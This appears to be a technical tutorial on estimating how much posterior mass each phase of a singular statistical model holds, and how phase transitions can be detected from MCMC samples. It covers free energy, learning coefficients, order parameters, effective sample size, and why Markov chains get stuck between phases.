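# Detecting which phase a Bayesian posterior occupies, and when it changes, by posterior sampling

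## What it means for a posterior to occupy a phase

A posterior distribution assigns a probability density to every setting of a model's parameters, given the data. For simple models with plenty of data, nearly all of the probability gathers in one small neighbourhood. In neural networks, mixture models and other models with hidden structure, it may instead split among several separate regions of parameter space, called phases, each corresponding to a different candidate explanation of the data. As the sample grows, most of the probability can move from one phase to another, which is called a Bayesian phase transition. Researchers look for transitions by drawing samples from the posterior and estimating how much probability each phase holds. However, sampling algorithms often fail to move between phases, so the samples may give wrong estimates of these probabilities.

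### Data, model and posterior

Suppose that n observations X_1, …, X_n come independently from an unknown true distribution q(x). A statistical model is a family of densities p(x|w), one for each parameter vector w with d components. The prior φ(w) is a density over parameters that the analyst fixes before seeing the data. The empirical loss is the average negative log-likelihood,

L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(X_i|w),

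so a low loss means that the parameter makes the observed data probable. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood. The likelihood equals exp(−nL_n(w)), and the posterior density is therefore proportional to

exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w).

The factor n in the exponent magnifies small differences in loss. A parameter whose loss is 0.01 higher than another's has a likelihood 2.7 times lower at n = 100 and about 22,000 times lower at n = 1,000.

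Sumio Watanabe, the founder of singular learning theory, calls a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the distribution changes as the parameters move, is positive definite (*Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, 2010). Every other model is singular, including neural networks, normal mixtures, hidden Markov models and Boltzmann machines. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives a typical cause of singularity: if one column of a network's weight matrix is zero, the matching row of the matrix before it can change without affecting the output.

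### Regions, masses and odds

A phase is a region of parameter space, usually around one kind of critical point of the loss. The choice of regions belongs to the analyst. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, require only that a finite collection of regions cover the space and that each contain, in its interior, a point where the loss is lowest for that region. For non-overlapping regions W_α, the unnormalised mass of phase α is

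Z_α = ∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw, with the integral taken over W_α.

The local free energy is F_α = −log Z_α, and the occupancy of the phase is Z_α / ΣZ, its share of the total posterior probability. The odds of phase B against phase A follow at once:

Z_B / Z_A = exp(−(F_B − F_A)) = exp(−ΔF).

Free energy is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. A difference of 2.3 nats makes the odds ten to one, and a difference of 4.6 nats makes them a hundred to one. Occupancy depends only on differences between free energies, so we don't need their absolute values, which are hard to compute.

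The free energy of the whole posterior, −log ΣZ, is a poor guide to how the mass is divided among the phases. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (2024) shows that with K phases, this free energy is at most log K below the smallest local free energy. For two phases, the gap is largest when they have equal mass, and even then it is only 0.69 nats.

Here F_α includes the region's prior mass. Chen and colleagues instead rescale the prior to total one inside each region and carry the region's prior mass as a separate term. Anyone comparing free energies under their convention has to add that term back before converting the difference into odds.

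### The learning coefficient

The mass of a phase depends on how low the loss goes in the region and how much volume lies close to the lowest point. The learning coefficient λ measures this volume. For a single parameter w with loss w², the parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill the interval from −√ε to √ε, which has length 2ε^(1/2). For the loss w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4). At ε = 0.0001 the lengths are 0.02 and 0.2, so the interval around the flatter minimum is ten times as long, and this ratio grows as ε shrinks. The exponents 1/2 and 1/4 are the learning coefficients of these minima.

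In general, the volume of parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum scales like ε^λ, sometimes with an extra power of log(1/ε). An ordinary quadratic bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2. Degenerate minima have smaller values because the loss is flat, or nearly flat, in some directions. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) apply this definition to the neighbourhood of one chosen parameter and call the result the local learning coefficient (LLC). They interpret it as a measure of complexity, since halving an already small ε means that specifying the parameter takes λ more bits.

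The same exponent λ determines how posterior mass scales with the sample size n. Parameters whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum have weights within a factor of about e of the largest. The volume of this set shrinks like n^(−λ), so minus its logarithm grows like λ log n. Direct integration gives the same scaling for the two one-dimensional losses. The integral of exp(−nw²) over the line is 1.77 n^(−1/2), and that of exp(−nw⁴) is 1.81 n^(−1/4).

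### The free energy formula and the critical sample size

Adding the cost of misfit to the cost of complexity gives the free energy formula,

F_α ≈ nL_α + λ_α log n + c_α,

where L_α is the lowest loss in the phase, λ_α is the learning coefficient there and c_α collects everything that changes little with n. Watanabe proved the underlying expansion for large n, under technical conditions that include a real-analytic loss. It also contains a term in log log n for some minima, which Chen and colleagues fold into the constant. They treat it as an empirical question whether the formula is accurate at any particular finite n.

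Now let phase A be simple and somewhat inaccurate, and phase B accurate and complex. Write ΔL = L_B − L_A, which is negative, and Δλ = λ_B − λ_A, which is positive, with Δc defined likewise. The critical sample size is the n at which the two occupancies are equal, that is, the solution of

nΔL + Δλ log n + Δc = 0.

Below the crossing, the logarithmic term can outweigh the linear loss term, so a region without any optimal parameter can hold most of the mass, but the loss term dominates above it. If Δc is zero, the equation becomes n / log n = −Δλ/ΔL, and since n / log n increases once n exceeds 3, there is only one crossing in that range. Chen and colleagues point out that there is no crossing if B has a lower loss, learning coefficient and constant than A, because A then never holds more mass than B.

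If both phases are non-degenerate minima in d dimensions, each has λ = d/2, so the logarithmic terms cancel and only the constant can delay the dominance of the phase with lower loss. When the phases instead have equal loss, the linear term vanishes and posterior mass shifts towards the phase with the smaller λ, with the odds changing only as a power of n. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes transitions of this second kind, in which complexity falls, from the usual ones, in which complexity rises and loss falls.

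The constant can move the crossing a long way. For a non-degenerate minimum, it includes the negative log prior density at the minimum and half the log-determinant of the Fisher information. A standard normal prior contributes half the squared length of the parameter vector, which penalizes solutions that need large weights. Chen and colleagues treat this prior term as the leading part of the constant, but acknowledge that the constant and lower-order terms are not well understood.

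Symmetry also affects the constant c_α. Swapping two hidden units of a network, along with all their weights, leaves its function unchanged, so most solutions have copies elsewhere in parameter space. When the analyst counts g equivalent copies as one phase, its mass is g times the mass of one copy, and c_α falls by log g. In a network with six interchangeable hidden units, a solution that uses four of them in distinct roles and leaves two idle has 360 arrangements. A solution that uses five has 720, so symmetry lowers its c_α by 0.69 nats more. Continuous symmetries, such as rotations, instead add flat directions to the minimum, which lowers λ.

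A prior's hyperparameter can be a control parameter, as sample size can. Mixture models often have a Dirichlet prior on the mixing proportions, and *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* describes transitions that occur as the hyperparameter of that prior varies.

### How wide a transition is

The literature often speaks of the posterior "jumping" at the critical sample size. In a model of fixed size there is no jump. With two phases the occupancy of B is

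1 / (1 + exp(ΔF)),

a smooth S-shaped function that passes through one half where ΔF is zero. An invented case gives a sense of scale. Let ΔL = −0.01, Δλ = 2 and Δc = 0, which puts the critical sample size at 1,457.

| Sample size | ΔF in nats | Occupancy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7.4 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 2% |
| 1,200 | 2.2 | 10% |
| 1,457 | 0 | 50% |
| 1,700 | −2.1 | 89% |
| 2,000 | −4.8 | 99% |

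The width follows from the slope. Near the crossing ΔF is roughly a straight line in n, with slope dΔF/dn = ΔL + Δλ/n. The odds of A against B are 10:1 where ΔF equals ln 10 and 1:10 where it equals −ln 10. The two points are 2 ln 10 nats apart, so the number of samples between them is about

2 ln 10 / |dΔF/dn|.

In the invented case, the slope is −0.0086 nats per sample, which gives a width of 534 samples. Solving for the two points exactly gives 1,185 and 1,720, a width of 535. The slope also determines how far an error in the constant shifts the critical sample size. For example, doubling the number of B's copies changes the constant by 0.69 nats, which would make the crossing occur about 80 samples earlier.

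When Δc is zero, the width of the transition as a fraction of the critical sample size is 2 ln 10 / (Δλ(log n − 1)), evaluated at the crossing. In this example it is 37%. Multiplying both ΔL and Δλ by 100 leaves the critical sample size at 1,457 but reduces the width to about five samples, which would look like a jump on most plots. A transition is therefore sharp only when the phases differ greatly in complexity.

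At the other extreme, the straight-line estimate fails. If A has loss w⁴ + 0.01 and B has loss w² around a distant point, with equal prior density at both minima, the free energies cross near n = 122, but the estimated width is 579 samples, several times the critical sample size. The odds in favour of A never exceed 1.8 to 1, so A does not clearly dominate at any n, even though a critical sample size exists.

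The sample size at which the crossing occurs also varies from one dataset to the next, because the data are random. The calculations above leave this out by using a fixed loss gap, and Chen and colleagues often do so by replacing the empirical loss with its average over all possible data. For a real dataset, the log-likelihood gap between two parameters is a sum of n random terms, and its standard deviation grows like √n. If each term has a standard deviation of 0.1, the gap has a standard deviation of 3.8 nats at n = 1,457, enough to shift the crossing by roughly 440 samples. An occupancy curve averaged over many datasets will therefore be wider than the curve for any one of them.

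### Drawing samples

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is the standard way to draw from a distribution whose total mass nobody can compute. It runs a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before, and chooses the steps so that, over a long enough run, the fraction of time spent in any region approaches that region's probability. It needs only density ratios or gradients of the log density, neither of which depends on the unknown total. In Langevin methods, which are common for neural networks, each step moves slightly in the direction that increases the log posterior and then adds Gaussian noise. For large networks, even the long-run guarantee is uncertain. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) note in *From Global to Local* that existing convergence proofs for the stochastic-gradient versions assume limits on how fast the gradient grows, and that deep linear networks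 with more than one layer violate those limits.

A tempered posterior is the distribution proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w)) φ(w), in which the likelihood is raised to the power β, the inverse temperature. It is the prior at β = 0 and the ordinary posterior at β = 1, and it concentrates on the best-fitting parameters as β grows. Because β multiplies n in the formula, lowering β on a fixed dataset acts much like shrinking the sample. In the invented case, with 2,914 observations, the phases would balance at β = 0.5. A transition in sample size usually has a counterpart in temperature, which is why tempering can help to measure free energies and to move chains between phases.

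### Posterior mass, chain position and trained networks

It is easy to confuse where a model's posterior mass lies, where a Markov chain currently is, and where gradient training ends up.

The posterior mass of each phase depends only on the data, the model and the prior, not on the sampling algorithm. In the invented case, phase A holds 0.8% of the mass at n = 2,000 whether or not anyone samples from the posterior.

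A chain that starts in phase A at that sample size may nonetheless stay there for the whole run. Phase A is then metastable, meaning it has little mass but the chain takes very long to leave it. Time spent in a phase estimates occupancy only if the chain mixes, moving through the whole distribution often enough that the time spent in each region matches the region's probability. Some researchers confine the chain on purpose. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) places a Gaussian prior around a trained parameter and samples nearby to study the network at that point. Such samples describe the inside of one phase but can't be used to estimate that phase's share of the full posterior.

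Gradient training, by contrast, starts from one initial parameter and follows the loss downhill, with noise from the small batches of data it uses. Levine writes that singular learning theory is exact for Bayesian learning and that its bearing on gradient descent remains an open question. Chen and colleagues found a Bayesian transition in a small autoencoder, the toy model of superposition, that they never saw in training runs, and they state that the two kinds of transition need not be related. High loss barriers between two phases can keep training from moving between them without changing each phase's share of the posterior.

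Part of the gap comes from the order of two limits, infinite running time and zero noise. If the noise stays above zero, an ideal Langevin process converges to the posterior as running time goes to infinity, and the noise can then be reduced. If the noise goes to zero first, the process can get permanently stuck in a local minimum. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) reports agreement between trained networks and a Bayesian calculation, but its training procedure discards the runs that got stuck in poor minima.

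Theory gives some reason to expect noisy training to favour degenerate solutions too. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies a Langevin process that starts at zero loss, in the limit where the gradient dominates the noise. Larsson derives a candidate for its motion along the set of zero-loss parameters, but leaves open whether the process converges to that candidate. The candidate motion drifts strongly towards points with smaller learning coefficients. Because it moves continuously through the zero-loss set, it could not reach a phase with a still smaller learning coefficient in a part of the set not connected to the starting point, however much of the posterior that phase held.

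## Assigning posterior samples to phases

A sampler returns a list of parameter vectors w_1, …, w_S without phase labels. To estimate the occupancy of phase α, the analyst checks which vectors lie in the region W_α and counts them. The indicator function I_α(w) equals 1 if w lies in the region and 0 otherwise, and the occupancy estimate is its average over the samples,

p̂_α = (1/S) Σ I_α(w_s).

Even if the chain mixes, the accuracy of this average after a finite run depends on how often the chain moves between phases, and its meaning depends on how the analyst defines the regions.

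### The error of an occupancy estimate

For independent draws, the standard error of p̂ is √(p(1 − p)/S). Neighbouring states of a Markov chain resemble each other, so its draws carry less information, and the effective sample size (ESS) takes the place of S:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/ESS), with ESS = S / (1 + 2 Σ ρ_t),

where ρ_t is the correlation between values of the indicator t steps apart.

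The effective sample size (ESS) must be computed for the phase indicator itself, because the same draws can be efficient for estimating one quantity and inefficient for another. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (2019), a paper on convergence checks for Markov chains, makes this point and computes the ESS of an indicator for a small interval of one parameter. For several parameters, it suggests using boxes, spheres or clusters as the regions. The same calculation works for a phase.

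Suppose a chain leaves phase A with probability a at each step and leaves phase B with probability b, both small. Then ρ_t = (1 − a − b)^t, and the ESS is about S(a + b)/2. With 20,000 draws and a = b = 0.001, the ESS is 20 and the standard error of the occupancy is 0.11. The expected number of switches between phases is also 20. In the same run, a weight that varies only within phases could have an ESS in the thousands.

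In this two-state model, the occupancy p estimated from a run with N switches has a standard error of about 2p(1 − p)/√N. The corresponding standard error in the free-energy difference is about 2/√N nats, whatever the occupancy. It is about 0.45 nats with 20 switches and 0.1 nats with 400. In the invented example with a critical sample size of 1,457, an error of 0.45 nats would shift the estimated crossing by about 52 observations.

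When an estimated occupancy is near 0 or 1, an interval of plus or minus two standard errors can include values below 0 or above 1. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* avoids this problem for cumulative probabilities by using quantiles of a beta distribution with parameters ESS·p̂ + 1 and ESS·(1 − p̂) + 1. The same formula applies to occupancies. For p̂ = 0.5 and an ESS of 20, the central 90% interval runs from 0.33 to 0.67. The paper recommends at least four chains and an ESS estimate that accounts for differences between them. If the chains are stuck in separate modes, this estimate is close to the number of modes found, whereas an ESS computed from one chain can be far too high.

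### What zero visits show

When no sample falls in a phase, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is wrong. If the draws were independent, all S of them would miss a phase of occupancy p with probability (1 − p)^S, which is below 5% once p exceeds about 3/S. So if none of 20,000 independent draws fell in the phase, an occupancy above 0.015% would be implausible.

A Markov chain doesn't provide this bound, because an indicator that is always zero has no measurable correlations and so no ESS. Stan's *ess_mean*, a standard function for computing the ESS, returns a missing value if all the draws in any chain are equal. RDocumentation's *ess_mean* page explains that you can't tell from constant draws whether the quantity has to be constant or merely happened to be. The ESS of the loss or of a weight can't be used instead, because it measures movement within the phases the chain visited.

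In the two-state model, a chain that starts in A and never leaves gives an upper bound on a but no information about b, and the occupancy of B, a/(a + b), depends on both. With a = 0.00005, a chain has a 37% chance of spending all 20,000 steps in A, yet if b is a hundred times smaller than a, B holds 99% of the posterior. If the analyst already knows about B, starting further chains there can provide an estimate of b. If those chains leave after 100 steps on average, b is about 0.01, and with a below 0.00015, B holds less than 1.5% of the posterior.

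### Order parameters and symmetry

Analysts usually assign a posterior sample to a phase by reducing its many components to one or two numbers, called order parameters. An order parameter should take clearly different values in different phases, with few samples in between. It should also stay the same under any symmetry that changes the parameters but not the model's predictions, such as renumbering the hidden units, because otherwise it can split one phase into many.

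Plummer (2026) makes this requirement precise in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*. A quantity is distribution-invariant if it has the same value for any two parameters that give the same predictive distribution. Equivalently, it is a function of the predictive distribution alone.

Plummer's simplest example is a mixture of two equally weighted normal components with means μ and −μ. Changing the sign of μ only swaps the components, so |μ| is distribution-invariant but μ is not. An analyst who tracked μ could mistake its two signs for two phases. If the prior treats both signs alike, the exact posterior gives them equal probability at every temperature. Plummer describes the posterior as settling on one sign at high inverse temperature, but under such a prior only a sampling chain can do this.

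In reduced-rank regression, the coefficient matrix is a product B = UVᵀ of two narrow matrices. Multiplying U by an invertible matrix R, and V by the inverse transpose of R, leaves B unchanged, so the individual entries of U and V are arbitrary. The singular values, which measure how much B stretches vectors along its main directions, depend only on B. Plummer tracks the second singular value, which falls towards zero as B approaches rank one.

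For a network with interchangeable hidden units, individual weight vectors fail the test because renumbering the units permutes them. Plummer proposes functionals of the predictor, meaning numbers computed from the function the network represents. Examples are the function's mean squared size over the data distribution and spectral properties of its Jacobian, the matrix of its derivatives.

In an experiment with ten hidden units, however, Plummer uses a different quantity. If unit j has incoming weight w_j and outgoing weight a_j, its strength is s_j = |a_j||w_j|, and the effective number of active units is

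N_eff = (Σ s_j)² / Σ s_j².

N_eff equals 1 if only one unit has nonzero strength and 10 if all ten are equally strong. It does not depend on the order of the units or on how each unit's strength is divided between its two weights. But it is not strictly distribution-invariant, because replacing a single active unit with two identical ones, each with half the outgoing weight, leaves the function unchanged but raises N_eff from 1 to 2.

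Plummer calls the posterior average of such a quantity an "order parameter" and also studies its fluctuations. An average can hide coexisting phases, because a mean N_eff of 4.5 could come from samples near 4.5 or from equal numbers of samples near 4 and 5. Only a histogram of the individual values distinguishes these cases.

A symmetric order parameter can also make it harmless for a chain to get stuck in one ordering of a network's hidden units. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) uses the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) to sample one-hidden-layer ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. NUTS is a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which proposes distant moves by simulating a particle that moves over the posterior surface. NUTS chooses how long each simulated path should be. On average, the chains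 changed the ordering of their hidden units less than once per run. If the prior treats the units alike, a chain confined to one ordering can still estimate the occupancies correctly, provided that the phases don't depend on the ordering and the chain moves freely between phases.

### Counting phases in a small ReLU network

Carroll, in *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, describes a 2021 master's thesis that counted posterior samples in this way. The thesis keeps the model fixed and varies the true distribution, so the control parameter is a property of the data source rather than the sample size. The model has two inputs and computes

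f(x, w) = c + Σ q_i ReLU(⟨w_i, x⟩ + b_i),

where w_i and b_i are the incoming weights and bias of unit i, q_i is its outgoing weight and c is an output bias. The inputs are uniform on the square from −1 to 1, and the prior on every parameter is standard normal.

Multiplying w_i and b_i by a positive number and dividing q_i by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Carroll removes this scaling symmetry by computing the effective weight ŵ_i = |q_i|w_i. Carroll handles permutations by plotting all the units on the same two axes and defining each phase to include every ordering of them. The absolute value loses the sign of q_i, so the effective weights reproduce the function only if q_i is not negative. All the true outgoing weights are 1, and Carroll discards samples with a negative q_i as outliers.

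In the node-degeneracy experiment, the model and the true network each have two hidden units. The true network's units have incoming weights (cos θ, sin θ) and (−cos θ, sin θ), and both have a bias of −1/3. As θ rises from 0 to π/2, the two weight vectors rotate towards each other until they coincide. A single unit with twice the weight can then represent the function, so the other is not needed.

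Carroll defines the phases by annuli, ring-shaped regions in the plane of effective weights. A sample belongs to the non-degenerate phase if both effective weights have length within ε of 1. It belongs to the degenerate phase if one length is within ε of 0 and the other within ε of 2. All other samples fall outside both phases.

For each true distribution, Carroll ran four trials of 20,000 samples with HMC and NUTS and averaged the results. The degenerate phase became preferred at θ = 1.26, although it contains no exact solution until θ reaches π/2. At π/2 it held most of the posterior mass, and the non-degenerate phase held very little. Carroll explains the change by the trade-off between accuracy and complexity. The degenerate phase fits better as θ grows, and it needs five parameters rather than nine. Carroll uses the parameter count as a proxy for complexity because the usual definition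 of the learning coefficient doesn't apply to a ReLU network, whose loss is not analytic.

At θ = π/2, both phases contain parameters that compute the true function exactly. A distribution-invariant quantity in Plummer's strict sense would have the same value for all of them, so it could not separate the phases. An order parameter that separates them should not change under permutation and scaling, which apply to every parameter of the network, but should depend on whether a unit is idle. Annuli in the effective weights and N_eff both meet this requirement.

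The weight-cancellation experiment uses three hidden units, with true weight vectors 120 degrees apart. Initially the vectors have equal length and sum to zero, so reversing all three and their biases gives the same function once the output bias c is adjusted. In one arrangement, all three units are active in the central region of input space and their slopes cancel. In the other, none is active there. For each arrangement, Carroll places a small ball around each of the three target points and assigns a sample to the corresponding phase if each ball contains one effective weight.

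Carroll then stretched one of the true vectors by a factor ϑ between 1 and 3, so the cancelling arrangement no longer fit exactly for ϑ > 1. The posterior preferred the non-cancelling arrangement even at ϑ = 1, where both fit perfectly, so there was no exchange of dominance. Carroll suspects that the two phases have equal learning coefficients and differ in their finer geometry. Near ϑ = 2, samples from the cancelling phase disappeared, which Carroll interprets as a second-order transition in which the phase ceases to exist. The absence of samples is weak evidence for this, because even 80,000 independent draws would probably miss a phase holding 1/200,000 of the posterior, whether or not it still contained a local minimum.

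Carroll relied on counts and plots because free energies and learning coefficients were too difficult to estimate precisely by sampling. The normal prior is centred on zero and may itself favour an idle unit, so Carroll repeated the node-degeneracy experiment with a flatter prior and still found the degenerate phase preferred. But the chains became very unstable and returned samples with very high loss, a sign that they were not converging to the posterior. Carroll did not tune them further, so the check is only limited evidence that the preference does not come from the prior.

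### Samples near a boundary

At small sample sizes, the posterior around each minimum is wide, and some of its mass lies across the phase boundary. Suppose phase A surrounds a minimum with loss w⁴, phase B surrounds one with quadratic loss at w = 1, and the boundary is halfway between them. At n = 8, about 7.7% of the distribution exp(−nw⁴) lies beyond the boundary, compared with 2.3% of the distribution around B. At n = 50, the shares are 0.2% and less than 0.0001%. A larger share of the samples around the flatter minimum is misclassified, so the simpler phase tends to be undercounted. In this example, at n = 8, the counts would be equal when B had 47% of the mass, an error of 0.12 nats in the log ratio of the masses.

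More data doesn't help separate phases that are parts of one continuous family. At θ = π/2 in Carroll's first experiment, two units can split the true unit's output in any proportion c to 1 − c, which gives effective weights of lengths 2c and 2(1 − c). An even split belongs to the non-degenerate phase and a split with c near 0 or 1 belongs to the degenerate phase, but there is no gap between them. Rügamer shows that if each unit's share is divided evenly between its incoming and outgoing weights, neither the network's function nor the density of a Gaussian prior changes along the family.

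Rügamer also derives that when k units share the work of one, their proportions follow a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to (p + 1)/2, where p is the number of inputs. In simulations with groups of 2 to 14 units, the sampled proportions closely matched this formula. A bias acts as an extra constant input, so for Carroll's network p is 3 and the density of c is 6c(1 − c), which is highest at an even split. The table applies Carroll's definitions to this density with different tolerances ε.

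| Tolerance ε | Non-degenerate | Degenerate | Neither | Odds of non-degenerate to degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% | 1.5% | 84% | 10.3 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 5.6% | 65% | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | 44% | 12% | 44% | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 0% | 2.2 |

The choice of ε alone changes the free-energy difference by 1.5 nats. Carroll's samples favoured the degenerate phase, contrary to the order in the table, probably because Rügamer's formula measures volume only in a thin band of uniform width around the family. A nearly idle unit can point in almost any direction with little effect on the fit, so the degenerate end has extra posterior volume outside the band.

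Two phases can also merge. Carroll illustrates this with the loss (w + s)²(w − s)⁴, where s shrinks to zero as a control parameter changes. The minima at −s and s have learning coefficients 1/2 and 1/4, and when they meet, the loss becomes w⁶, with a learning coefficient of 1/6. Before they meet, the barrier between them is 1.4ns⁶ nats high. At n = 1,000 this is 22 nats for s = 0.5 but 1 nat for s = 0.3. At s = 0.3 the two regions are no longer separate phases, but counting the samples on each side of zero still gives two occupancies. A histogram of w would show that the peaks have merged.

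### An "other" class, clustering and repeated counts

Analysts may not know all the phases in advance. If they assign every sample to the nearest phase on their list, they will count samples from an unlisted phase as members of listed ones. An "other" class, like the samples outside both of Carroll's phases, prevents this. If A has 20% of the samples, B has 30% and the remaining 50% are in neither, the odds of B against A are 1.5 to 1, but B does not dominate the posterior. If the "other" class grows with the sample size, its samples are worth inspecting, since they may contain an unlisted phase. Samples that an outlier filter removes belong in this class too, unless there is separate evidence that the sampler produced them in error.

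Clustering can suggest which phases are missing, but the distance between samples has to respect the model's symmetries. On raw weights, ordinary k-means clustering can create a separate cluster for each ordering of the hidden units. A better distance first removes the scaling of each unit and then takes the smallest distance over all orderings,

d(w, w′) = min over π of ‖ŵ − πŵ′‖,

where π permutes the units and ŵ here includes the rescaled biases. Ten hidden units have 3.6 million orderings, but for one hidden layer, standard algorithms for the assignment problem find the best pairing without trying them all. The analyst could instead compare the predictions of two networks on a fixed set of inputs. That removes every redundancy at once, but it would also merge Carroll's degenerate and non-degenerate phases at θ = π/2.

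If the true network is known, as in a simulation, sampled units can be matched to its units. Rügamer assigns each sampled unit to the true unit whose incoming weights are closest in direction. This works less well for a nearly inactive unit, because its direction has little effect on the predictions, so counting active units also requires a threshold on strength. A geometric rule may suffice when the phases have a recognisable shape. Chen and colleagues study phases that surround regular polygons in the toy model of superposition, and they identify these phases by counting the vertices of a convex hull.

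Under any assignment rule, the analyst can recount the same samples with several boundaries. If few samples lie between the phases, a moderate shift in the boundary will hardly change the occupancies. If the estimated critical sample size changes between boundaries by more than its Monte Carlo error, the estimate depends on how the phases are defined, and the analyst should report the range of estimates with the boundaries that produced it.

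## Why Markov chains get stuck in one phase

Well-chosen phase boundaries are of little use if the chain rarely crosses them. The crossing rate determines both the error of an occupancy estimate and how long a run must be before its starting point stops mattering. The two-state model shows how the error and the required run length are related.

### A chain with two states

As before, let a be the probability per step of moving from A to B, and b that of moving from B to A. Let p_t be the probability that the chain is in B after t steps. Then

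p_{t+1} = p_t(1 − b) + (1 − p_t)a.

Setting p_{t+1} equal to p_t gives the stationary occupancy of B, p = a/(a + b). Subtracting p from both sides gives

p_t − p = (1 − a − b)^t (p_0 − p).

When a and b are small, the influence of the starting point therefore falls by a factor of e about every 1/(a + b) steps, a period called the relaxation time. So the earlier approximation for the ESS, S(a + b)/2, equals one independent draw for every two relaxation times.

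Suppose a chain moves from phase A to phase B with probability a = 0.001 per step, and back with probability b = 0.0001. Phase B then holds 91% of the mass, and the relaxation time is 909 steps. A run of 20,000 steps switches phase 3.6 times on average. Its effective sample size is 11, so the standard error of the estimated occupancy is 0.09. Estimates from shorter runs depend mostly on the phase in which the chain started.

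| Steps | Average estimate for B, starting in A | Average estimate for B, starting in B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 36% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 83% | 92% |
| 100,000 | 90% | 91% |

The two-state model is a good approximation when the chain explores each phase much faster than it leaves. But a real chain may cross the boundary several times before it settles in one phase, so counting every crossing overstates the number of independent switches. Counting a switch only when the chain reaches the interior of the other phase avoids most of this error.

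### Loss barriers

To move between two phases, a chain with short steps has to pass through the parameters between them. Every continuous path from one minimum to the other has a point of highest loss. On the path where that highest loss is lowest, this point is typically a saddle. The loss barrier Δ is the loss at this point minus the loss at the minimum where the chain starts. If the prior density is flat, the posterior density at this point is exp(−nΔ) times the density at the starting minimum.

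Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews what follows for the time a chain needs to escape. The review considers a continuous-time Langevin process whose stationary density is proportional to exp(−V/ε), where V is a potential and ε is the noise level. Setting V to the loss and ε to 1/n gives the posterior under a flat prior. In one dimension, the mean time to cross from a minimum at w_A over a barrier at w* is then about

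2π / √(L″(w_A)|L″(w*)|) · exp(nΔ).

The exponential factor usually matters most. For a barrier of 0.01, it equals 148 at n = 500, about 22,000 at n = 1,000 and about 490 million at n = 2,000. Woodard, Schmidler and Huber (2009), in *Conditions for Rapid Mixing of Parallel and Simulated Tempering on Multimodal Distributions*, call this torpid mixing, meaning that the spectral gap, their measure of convergence speed, shrinks exponentially with the size of the problem. In the two-state model, the spectral gap equals a + b.

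The time a chain takes to escape a phase is close to exponentially distributed. One proof that Berglund sketches divides time into blocks and treats each block as a fresh attempt to leave, with the same small chance of success. A chain that has already stayed in a phase for a million steps therefore has about the same expected time left there as one that has just settled in it.

The formula breaks down at a degenerate minimum, where L″ is zero. A more general expression for one dimension, also in Berglund's review, puts the mean escape time at roughly

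n × (integral of exp(−nL) over the phase) × (integral of exp(nL) across the barrier).

Under a flat prior, the first integral is proportional to the mass of the phase, so it scales like n^(−λ). If the barrier is the same, escaping a minimum with loss w⁴ therefore takes longer than escaping one with loss w², by a factor that grows like n^(1/4).

*Geometric Characterization of the Eyring-Kramers Formula* (Avelin, Julin and Viitasaari, 2022) treats flat minima and flat saddles in many dimensions, motivated partly by neural networks. It derives an upper bound on the mean transition time that accounts for the shape of the pass using its capacity, a term from electrostatics. The capacity is proportional to the area of the pass's smallest cross-section divided by the length of the path through it, both measured with weights that depend on the loss. Capacities add when several alternative passes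 of the same height connect two phases, and the reciprocals of the capacities add when the chain must cross several passes one after another.

A low loss barrier doesn't guarantee a quick escape. In a stationary two-phase chain, the flows in the two directions balance, so Z_A·a = Z_B·b. At the critical sample size, Z_A = Z_B, so the escape rates a and b are equal. In the invented example, the critical sample size is n = 1,457, and phase B has a loss 0.01 lower than A. If the pass is 0.005 above A, it is 0.015 above B, and the barriers are 7.3 nats from A and 21.9 nats from B. The escape rates are still equal because A has a far larger volume of good parameters, so a chain in A spends nearly all its time away from the pass.

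### Narrow passages without a barrier

Volume alone can also trap a chain. For example, suppose two 21-dimensional unit cubes share a face, and a wall blocks that face except for a hole half a unit wide in each of its 20 directions. The hole covers 2^(−20) of the face, about a millionth. Even if the loss is the same throughout both cubes and the hole, a chain with steps much shorter than the hole's width crosses about a million times less often than it would without the wall.

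The bottleneck ratio covers barriers and narrow passages alike. For a region R, it is the probability that a stationary chain, given that it is in R, leaves R on the next step. Let Φ* be the smallest such ratio over all regions that hold at most half the mass. Wu (2015), in *18.445 Introduction to Stochastic Processes*, gives the bound

t_mix ≥ 1/(4Φ*).

Here t_mix is the number of steps after which, from any starting point, the chain's distribution assigns every region a probability within 1/4 of the correct one. The lower bound means that a chain can't mix quickly if some region with at most half the probability is hard to leave. For a two-state chain with a = b = 0.001, the bound is 250 steps and the exact mixing time is 347.

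In high dimensions, a posterior with a single peak can have a bottleneck too. Bandeira, Maillard and colleagues (2022), in *On free energy barriers in Gaussian priors*, illustrate this with a simplified model whose parameter is a unit vector in n dimensions. The log-likelihood is 1.05nm³, where m is the parameter's overlap (inner product) with the true vector. The likelihood always rises as the overlap grows, but the share of the sphere with overlap m shrinks roughly like (1 − m²)^(n/2). At n = 1,000, the log-likelihood and the log of this share give the following values, in nats relative to zero overlap.

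| Overlap | Log-likelihood | Log volume | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.37 | 53.2 | −73.6 | −20.4 |
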